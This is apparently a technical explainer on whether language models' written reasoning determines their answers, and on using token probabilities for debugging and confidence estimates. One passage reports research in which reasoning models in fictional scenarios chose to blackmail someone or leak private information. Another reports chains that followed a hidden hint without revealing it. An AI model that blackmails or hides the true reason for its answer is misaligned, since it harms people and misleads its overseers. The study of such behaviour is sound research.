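Two models could write the pens solution with identical token probabilities and still give very different forced answers. The values below are invented:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "24", model A | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "24", model B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Model A could have answered before writing anything, whereas model B needed the division in step 3. An ordinary log can't distinguish them.

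Even so, model A's steps may have influenced its answer. If step 3 had wrongly ended in "5", model A might have followed its own text and answered 20. Forced answering shows whether the remaining steps were needed to reach the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model used them.

The method also assumes that interrupting the model doesn't change its answer, which is doubtful for smaller models. When Boppana and colleagues tested versions of R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the chain, while the probe's predictions improved. They suggest that ending the thinking phase abruptly puts the model in a situation that wouldn't normally arise.

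Rescaling can hide how little probability the model gave to the answer letters. Boppana and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1. If A had a raw probability of 0.04 and the other letters had 0.01 each, A would appear to have 57%, although 93% of the probability went to tokens that weren't answers. To reduce this risk, they chose the prompts that most often produced a letter immediately.

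Asking a model to answer without reasoning is a poor substitute for forcing it to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. To force an answer, they wrote its opening themselves and usually let the model add at most 16 tokens. When they only asked, 29 open-weight models still gave longer answers a third of the time, even under a strict instruction to show no working.

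The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off. On maths problems, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over requested direct answers, but by 16.0 points over forced ones. The smaller gain understates how much the written steps mattered, because the model often wrote them even when asked for a direct answer.

In forecasting, written reasoning seems to add little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that when a model was forced to answer before reasoning, its answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 points and mostly increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely. The paper concludes that the model has largely chosen its answer before the reasoning begins. But the answers differed on a third of the questions,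 so this conclusion doesn't hold for every chain of reasoning.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answering to find when the model can first give the correct answer, and counts every later step as performative. The paper calls this temporal faithfulness and separates it from logical faithfulness (whether the written premises entail the answer) and causal faithfulness (whether the steps caused it). The distinction matters because a model might make a lucky early guess, abandon it, and then have to work the answer out. A rule based only on timing would still label that work performative.

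### The sentence at which the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, ran forced answering after every sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on maths, logic and science problems. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its leading answer after sentence $i$, the commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence with the largest increase:

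$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Across 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b on MATH500, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was usually close to either its starting level or its final level. So in most chains, the answer emerged at a single sentence rather than gradually.

Before the boundary, the models often had a different leading answer. These temporary answers had an average probability of 0.69 in gpt-oss-20b's MATH500 chains, and separate chains for the same problem tended to include the same ones. This is good evidence that the answer was not yet settled. After the boundary, confidence stayed high while the text still contained hedges and rechecks.

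The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma's chains and 43% to 68% through gpt-oss-20b's. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question.

The choice of chains may explain part of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which would exclude many of the easy questions that produced the most performative reasoning in the other study. They also kept only chains in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, so confidence must rise substantially in each chain, though not necessarily at a single sentence.

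As a further test, they changed numbers at random by up to 5 in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME 2025 problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the chain, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. When they changed half of the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes up to the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

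Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. Changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, even though everything before the boundary was intact. The later text therefore evidently affected the answers, which counts against the strong version of their claim. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because removing the rest of the chain left no correct later text from which the model could recover.

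In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for early commitment without interrupting the chain. At the end of each step, they applied the network's final matrix to its internal states and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps.

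In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal barely changed during the step. Li and colleagues interpret most of these steps as text the model writes after settling on an answer. Cutting a chain at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. This gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because steps written after the model settles on an answer come later by definition, and a random cut is more likely to remove work the model still needs.

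Their replacement test is more convincing. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the text of these steps, but it fell more when they replaced neighbouring or random steps. However, they tracked only the correct answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong one would count as uncommitted.

### Corrupting and deleting steps

If the answer depends on a step, an error in that step should affect it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on chains that led to correct answers:

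1. They changed one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32".
2. They deleted everything after it.
3. They measured how far the logit of the correct answer was above that of its closest rival, and compared this margin with the one from the original chain.

If $m$ is the margin, the effect of the corruption is

$$\frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{original}}|} \times 100$$

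A fall from 4 to 1 gives an effect of 75%. A negative value means that the model favored the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. Gemma 2 9B had an average effect of -52.5% on logic puzzles about invented creatures, although it got 99% of the puzzles right.

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step whose corruption has the largest average effect. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and report that steps beyond it have little or even negative effect on the answer. Their own results vary more than this:

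| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 steps | Step 6 (75%) | Step 5 (63%) | Step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets, 12 steps | Step 11 (92%) | Step 11 (92%) | Step 9 (75%) |
| Logic puzzles, 16 steps | Step 16 (100%) | Step 16 (100%) | Step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. In two cases, the last step had the largest effect, so the model had no later steps to ignore. The study also covers only three small models without reasoning training, with 100 examples per task.

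Deleting the later steps also makes a small effect ambiguous, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. If corrupting a step has little effect, the model may not rely on that step, or the earlier steps may already have been enough to determine the answer.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, try to separate these possibilities by testing each step in two contexts. They change numbers in the step while keeping the earlier steps intact, then repeat the comparison with altered numbers in the earlier steps as well. Each time, they use forced answering to get the probability of the model's original final answer. If $P_{cs}$ is that probability, with $c$ and $s$ equal to 1 for an intact context or step and 0 for an altered one, the True-Thinking Score is

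$$\text{TTS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(|P_{11} - P_{10}| + |P_{01} - P_{00}|\right)$$

A model might solve the pens problem and then add a line to check the result. If the earlier steps are intact, changing the check might lower the probability of "24" only from 0.99 to 0.95. If the earlier steps contain errors, a correct check might raise it from 0.10 to 0.80. The score is the average of these two differences, 0.04 and 0.70, which is 0.37. A test that altered only the check would find just the 0.04 drop, so the check would appear to have almost no effect.

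Most steps scored low. On maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps had little effect on accuracy, but removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

The score may still undervalue early steps, because it measures each step's effect on the answer immediately after that step. After "Split 18 into groups of 3", a model that needs to write out its working may give "24" a low probability whether or not someone has altered the line. The step would then get a low score even if the later calculation depended on it. This could be one reason why later steps scored higher on average, a result that fits poorly with the claim that steps near the end of a chain have less influence.

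Deleting one sentence at a time has a related weakness, because a chain of thought may repeat a step the model needs. Basu and Chakraborty (2026, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*) found that single deletions changed only about 1% of Kimi-K2.5's answers on GSM8K, although its accuracy was 94 points higher with a chain of thought than without one. They conclude that its individual steps are interchangeable, but redundancy could produce the same result. If a chain contains "18 / 3 = 6" twice, deleting either copy leaves the other, even though deleting both might make the model fail.

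The 94-point gain is probably inflated. Without a chain of thought, Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% right when labeling reviews as positive or negative, where random guessing would get about half right. The model may often have failed to produce a usable answer, and the same problem could have lowered its baseline on GSM8K.

### Whether an altered chain represents normal behaviour

Corruption tests assume that a model treats altered text as it would its own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption can fail. They studied fictional scenarios in which reasoning models often decided to blackmail someone or expose private information, and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or proposed alternatives.

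Some of the inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in a different context. They barely changed the models' decisions. The researchers then resampled from the same position until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail or the disclosures.

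A small effect in a corruption test may therefore mean only that the model disregarded text that didn't fit, even if it normally uses its own reasoning. This problem may be less severe when researchers change a single digit than when they insert a whole sentence. It affects forced answering less, because the model wrote everything before the cut and researchers add only the prompt for an answer.

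Macar and colleagues also found that models often restate a deleted idea later in the chain. To measure an idea's full effect, the researchers resampled until it stayed out of the rest of the chain. By this measure, sentences that proposed a plan had the most influence on the decision to blackmail, while statements about self-preservation had almost none. A test that deletes a sentence and immediately asks for an answer would miss any later restatement.

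Steps can also settle an answer without revealing what prompted them. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. They selected 40 chains, one per question, that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then put the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

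Moving more sentences made the model choose the hinted option more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The written steps influenced the answer even though they concealed the reason for it, so a chain of thought can pass a causal test and still be a misleading explanation.

### How late in the network a prediction settles

The deep-thinking ratio, which counts the "deep-thinking" tokens described earlier, avoids altered text altogether. Chen and colleagues measure the distance between each layer's provisional probabilities and the final ones with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A token's settling depth $c_t$ is the first layer at which this distance falls to 0.5 or below. For a response of $T$ tokens from a network with $L$ layers, the ratio is the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers:

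$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85L \rceil\right]$$

In a network with 36 layers, a token counts if it settles at layer 31 or later.

Chen and colleagues correlated this ratio with accuracy using the same five-group method as for mean logprob, with 25 responses per question. They also tested several other measures. Each cell below gives the correlation for the deep-thinking ratio, then the one for mean logprob. "Low", "medium" and "high" are reasoning levels, and HMMT is another mathematics competition.

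| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 0.840 / 0.897 | 0.930 / 0.872 | 0.305 / 0.761 | 0.976 / 0.984 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.715 / 0.795 | 0.862 / 0.817 | 0.941 / 0.706 | 0.795 / 0.973 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 0.905 / 0.700 | 0.796 / 0.705 | 0.972 / 0.750 | 0.845 / 0.854 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 0.730 / 0.548 | 0.373 / 0.579 | 0.689 / -0.695 | 0.935 / 0.984 |
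| gpt-oss-20b, medium | -0.192 / 0.195 | 0.161 / 0.616 | 0.247 / 0.447 | 0.718 / 0.914 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.824 / 0.809 | 0.610 / 0.455 | 0.932 / 0.537 | 0.962 / 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.430 / -0.037 | 0.974 / 0.961 | 0.902 / 0.879 | 0.885 / 0.068 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | -0.657 / -0.857 | 0.855 / -0.008 | 0.911 / -0.803 | 0.828 / 0.589 |

The deep-thinking ratio averages 0.687 and mean logprob averages 0.527, but mean logprob does better in 12 of the 32 cells. Most of the difference in averages comes from the DeepSeek and Qwen models. For the six gpt-oss variants, the deep-thinking ratio averages 0.70 and mean logprob 0.67. Favouring shorter responses gives an average of 0.594, which is also higher than mean logprob's.

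As with mean logprob, five groups are a weak basis for a correlation, because accuracies of 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74% could give a perfect correlation of 1. A single correlation from five points would also have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only 12 of the 32 correlations for the deep-thinking ratio exceed that threshold, and two are negative.

The perplexity results raise a more basic doubt about the table. Perplexity is $e^{-\bar{\ell}}$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the mean logprob, so both measures rank the responses by confidence in the same order and should produce the same five groups. Yet perplexity's average correlation was only 0.219, even with its sign reversed so that higher values mean more confidence. For gpt-oss-20b at medium level on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.616 for mean logprob and -0.677 for perplexity.

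The values for mean logprob and perplexity can differ somewhat because perplexity stretches the gaps between the least confident responses. But two sets of five values that rise in the same order always have a correlation of at least 0.25. Since the value for mean logprob is 0.616, the value for perplexity couldn't be lower than about -0.61. Either Chen and colleagues grouped the responses differently for the two measures, or the table contains an error.

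Accuracy is also not deliberation, and the ratio measures computation inside the network, not whether the answer depends on the written steps.

Another experiment in the paper supports this distinction. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 responses per problem from gpt-oss-120b, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote of their answers. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 94.7% when they computed the ratio from only the first 50 tokens and 94.0% when they used the whole response. The responses averaged about 6,400 tokens, so the useful signal was available when the model had written very little of its working.

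## What is a token-probability log useful for in debugging?

A log of token probabilities shows where a model could easily have written something else. Developers can use it to catch borderline classifications, vague instructions and formatting faults, and to rank several answers to the same question. They can do this without knowing whether the model's reasoning steps determined its answer.

### Setting a threshold for a one-word answer

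The log is easiest to use when one token is the whole answer. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-4o mini sorted headlines into Technology, Politics, Sports and Art. For two clear headlines, it gave the chosen label a probability of almost 100%. For a third, about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it chose "Art" at 97.23%, with "Sports" next at 1.39%. A program could accept labels above a threshold and send the rest to a person.

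A threshold of 0.95 would accept the tennis headline, and one of 0.99 would send it for review. To choose between them, a developer needs headlines that people have already labelled. Suppose there are 1,000 of these. The model gives 900 of its labels a probability above 0.99, and 9 of those are wrong, as are 20 of the other 100. A threshold of 0.99 would catch 20 of the 29 errors while sending a tenth of the headlines to reviewers. Raising it further might not catch many of the remaining nine, because the model may have given those labels probabilities very close to 1.

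### Finding an ambiguous instruction

In another of OpenAI's examples, GPT-4o mini had to act as an autocomplete tool and "complete this sentence". After "My least favorite TV show", it gave "is" and "My" a probability of 49.25% each. "My" would start the sentence again, so the model was about equally likely to return only the missing words or the full sentence.

The low probability of "is" mainly reflects uncertainty about the format, rather than about what the user will write, as OpenAI claims. If we leave out "My", "is" has 97% of the remaining probability. A developer who missed this might suppress a good suggestion. Adding "return only the words that come next" to the prompt should fix the problem, and a second log would show whether "My" had dropped out of the alternatives.

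### Spotting formatting and tokenisation faults

Different tokens can look identical on screen. In the same autocomplete test, "show" appears twice in one list of alternatives, at 56.18% and 0.03%. Such tokens may differ only in a leading space, which the byte values the API returns for each token can confirm. If a classifier gave "Art" 0.55 and the same word with a leading space 0.40, the label would look doubtful although its total probability was 0.95. Adding the two probabilities before applying a threshold avoids this problem.

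A single character can take several tokens. GPT-4o wrote the blue heart emoji as two tokens, one with three bytes and one with a single byte, and neither is valid text alone. The emoji example in OpenAI's guide joins the bytes of all the tokens before decoding them. The guide's highlighter decodes each token separately, which works for plain English but would cause an error on this emoji. If a colour display shows broken symbols, the developer should check the decoding before looking for a fault in the model.

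### Comparing two versions of a prompt

OpenAI suggests comparing results by perplexity, which is lower when the model is more confident. GPT-4o mini had a perplexity of 1.16 on its reply when asked whether AI had grown in the last decade, and 1.23 when asked for its thoughts on AI's future.

Low perplexity is a poor reason to prefer one prompt, though, because stricter wording can make replies more predictable without making them more accurate. It is safer to run both versions on questions with known answers and look at the probability of the correct answer. If $p_i$ is that probability for question $i$, the average log loss over $N$ questions is

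$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and lower is better. Suppose version A gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 on all ten test headlines. Version B gives it 0.99 on nine, but on the tenth it gives 0.99 to a wrong label and 0.01 to the correct one. Version B is more confident in what it writes (0.99 on average, compared with 0.80), but its log loss is 0.47, compared with 0.22 for version A.

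### Finding where a wrong answer branched off

When an answer is wrong, the log can show whether the model nearly wrote something better. In the physics problem, the model wrote "9", but "8", the first digit of the correct result, was a likely alternative.

Some methods search for such points automatically. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that token confidence drops sharply when a solution drifts towards a wrong answer, so the method goes back to just before the drop and tries other tokens. *Fork-Think with Confidence* writes one solution, then starts new ones from the position where confidence was lowest. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that solutions with more tokens below a probability of 0.1 were less often correct. Harder problems may produce more of these tokens, which could explain part of the link.

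The token with the lowest probability isn't always the error. In the football example, the harmless "At" had a much lower probability than the wrong word "left". A developer who knows the right answer should therefore find the first wrong step by reading the output, then check the alternatives listed there. The correct word, "right", was listed as an alternative to "left", so another run could well have avoided the mistake. If the correct token isn't listed, running the prompt again is less likely to help, and the prompt may lack something the model needs.

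Searching for the faulty step doesn't require probabilities. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model looks for its own first error, and the software then cuts the chain just before that step and regenerates the rest.

### Dropping low-confidence chains

If a model solves a problem many times, a program can take a majority vote of the answers. DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses token probabilities to decide which chains get a vote. It measures confidence at position $t$ from the $k$ most likely candidates:

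$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)}$$

The average negative log-probability across the candidate tokens is higher when the model is more certain, because a dominant candidate leaves the others with tiny probabilities. For example, it is 3.08 for three candidates at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, but 1.10 for three at one-third each.

DeepConf averages these values over stretches of the chain, typically 2,048 tokens long. One version scores a chain by its least confident stretch, and another by its last. DeepConf then keeps the highest-scoring chains and weights their votes by confidence. The table compares an ordinary vote among all 512 chains with a vote among the 10% with the most confident endings.

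| Model | AIME 2025, all chains | AIME 2025, top tenth | HMMT 2025, all chains | HMMT 2025, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 82.3% | 87.4% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 80.2% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.0% | 99.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The gains can be large but are not reliable. Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong. Each competition has only 30 problems, so gpt-oss-120b's gain on AIME amounts to less than one problem.

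DeepConf can also stop a chain early if its confidence falls below a threshold set from 16 complete chains. On AIME 2025, this version used 84.7% fewer tokens with gpt-oss-120b and scored 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the ordinary vote. But it also stopped sampling once the answers largely agreed, while the ordinary vote always used all 512 chains, so stopping low-confidence chains accounts for only part of the saving.

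*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that scores like DeepConf's barely changed the result of a vote among 128 chains unless the program discarded 90% of them. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested the least-confident-stretch score on 8,000 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, the score ranked right answers above wrong ones for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring shorter chains reached 0.715. After Mallappa controlled for length, the score was no better than chance.

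The lowest score in a chain, like the lowest score in a step, tends to fall as length increases. The MATH500 result comes from only 31 problems with both right and wrong answers, and it may not apply to the larger models in the table. Even so, anyone who filters chains by confidence should compare the results with those from filtering by length.

### Scoring steps, openings and the thinking phase

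*From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) describes SpecGuard, a system in which a small model drafts each step and a larger model rewrites it if it fails a check. The logprob of the step's least likely token counts for 30% of the check. The other 70% is how strongly the step draws on the question and earlier steps, measured from the network's attention (the mechanism that passes information between tokens).

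With two Qwen2.5-Math models, SpecGuard got 85.4% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% for the larger model alone. A version that used only the logprob check got 83.2%, one more problem out of 500 than the larger model. On GSM8K, it got 94.5%, slightly below the larger model's 94.7%. The least likely token may help decide which drafts to accept, but most of the gain in accuracy didn't come from the logprob check.

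In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini argue for and against the quality of student essays and GPT-5 mini grade the arguments. The spread of logprobs across the first three tokens was the best predictor of the overall grade in three of the four combinations of side and essay set. For arguments in favour of the essays in one set, the median logprob over the whole response was a better predictor.

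The correlations with the overall grade were modest, between 0.20 and 0.38. They would probably be somewhat lower on new essays, because Keramati and colleagues report the best of many measures. The first few tokens were more useful for spotting severe failures such as invented evidence, with an AUROC of up to 0.849. Both results are based on another model's assessment of an argument, so they don't show that early tokens can rank answers by correctness.

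Kong and colleagues designed their consilience score to favour solutions that begin uncertainly and end confidently. The score uses only the thinking phase:

$$S = C_{\text{final}} - 3\,C_{\text{initial}}$$

The two terms are the average confidence in the last and first fifths of that phase, after skipping the opening 5%. The program generates 64 solutions and picks the one with the highest score. For gpt-oss-120b on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, this raised accuracy from 65.7% for a single attempt to 69.7%. Picking the solution with the highest average confidence gave 64.5%. Including the final answer in the score lowered accuracy to 62.2%.

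The advantage was largest on problems of medium difficulty, where consilience picked a correct program 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.9% for average confidence. On HMMT 2025, however, one Qwen model scored slightly lower with consilience (52.0%) than with a single attempt (52.6%). Still, the results show that the pattern of confidence over a chain can rank solutions better than average confidence does.

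Kong and colleagues interpret low early confidence as a sign that the model has several possible approaches to the problem. The same score could also come from several possible wordings of the opening.

These methods rely only on a difference in token probabilities between better and worse outputs. That difference could arise even if the model had fixed every answer before its first step, so the methods can work without the model deliberating.

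### Reading the pens log

To know how far to trust the pens log, a developer first needs to establish whether its values are raw or processed. The "3" that begins step 1 has a probability of 0.96 at both temperature 1 and temperature 0.5, so the values are raw.

Next, the developer looks at the minimum token probability for each step, since a mean could hide a single low value. Step 2 stands out because "Split" has a low probability. The alternatives, "One" and "First", are also sensible ways to begin, so the log alone doesn't show whether the choice matters.

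To find out, the developer keeps the text up to that position, adds each of the three words in turn, and generates 50 endings from each. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Word that begins step 2 | Probability | Endings with "24", result A | Endings with "24", result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.46 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| One | 0.41 | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| First | 0.06 | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

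Result A would justify concluding that the low point is harmless, since all three openings nearly always lead to 24. It wouldn't show whether the model had the answer in advance.

Result B would justify treating "Split" as a real fork. Perhaps, after "One", the model often rounds the price of a pen to £1.33 and gets £23.94. Weighting each row by its probability gives an overall chance of 75% to 82% that the model answers 24, depending on what follows the openings the developer didn't test. This uncertainty wasn't visible in the original log, where "24" had a probability of 0.99. The developer could tell the model not to round before the end, then repeat the test.

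The last check is to force an answer before the first step. The developer puts "Answer:" right after the question and reads the probabilities of the next token. If "24" has a probability of 0.93, the model could have answered without the steps, though this wouldn't prove that it ignores them. The developer shouldn't then present the steps as the source of the answer, and could consider leaving them out to save tokens.

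Suppose instead that "24" has a probability of only 0.08 and "72", which is 18 × 4, has 0.55. The developer could conclude that the answer was not yet settled and that 24 became the most likely answer only after the model began writing. Forcing an answer after each later step would show where this change happened. Changing the "6" in step 3 would then test whether that number affected the answer.

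### When the provider returns no logprobs

Without logprobs, a developer can run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. As *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) points out, the cost rises with every run, and a few runs give only coarse scores. For example, if four of five answers match on each of two questions, both questions score 0.8, and the developer can't tell which is riskier.

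A developer can also change the input slightly. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups this with repeated sampling, because both compare several responses. If a headline's label changes when the categories appear in a different order, the headline is probably a borderline case. In an arithmetic problem, the developer can change the numbers and work out the new answer. If 3 pens now cost 5 pounds, 18 pens cost 30 pounds. A model that still answered 24 would be repeating a familiar solution.

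The option that takes the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), this adds little overhead to a single run, but the stated numbers are systematically too high. The wording of the request may also matter. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already ranks highest. Asking it to divide 100% among several candidates makes it assign some probability to the others.

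*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by running the model several times and averaging the confidence it stated in the runs that gave the most common answer.

Recent tests show that models differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367.

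Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading test from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 89%.

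On very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can be far too high and still help rank the problems by how likely the model is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 87 open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of solving each one before attempting it. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 9 conjectures, or 10.3%. Still, it solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the size of this difference is uncertain.

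Newer models' verdicts may match their stated confidence more closely. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found this improvement in models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over their predecessors. A closer match doesn't mean that the verdicts are correct as often as the stated confidence implies.

For small open-weight models, token probabilities are a better guide to whether an answer is right than the model's stated confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Entropy computed from the logits of a single run separates their right and wrong answers substantially better than stated confidence does.
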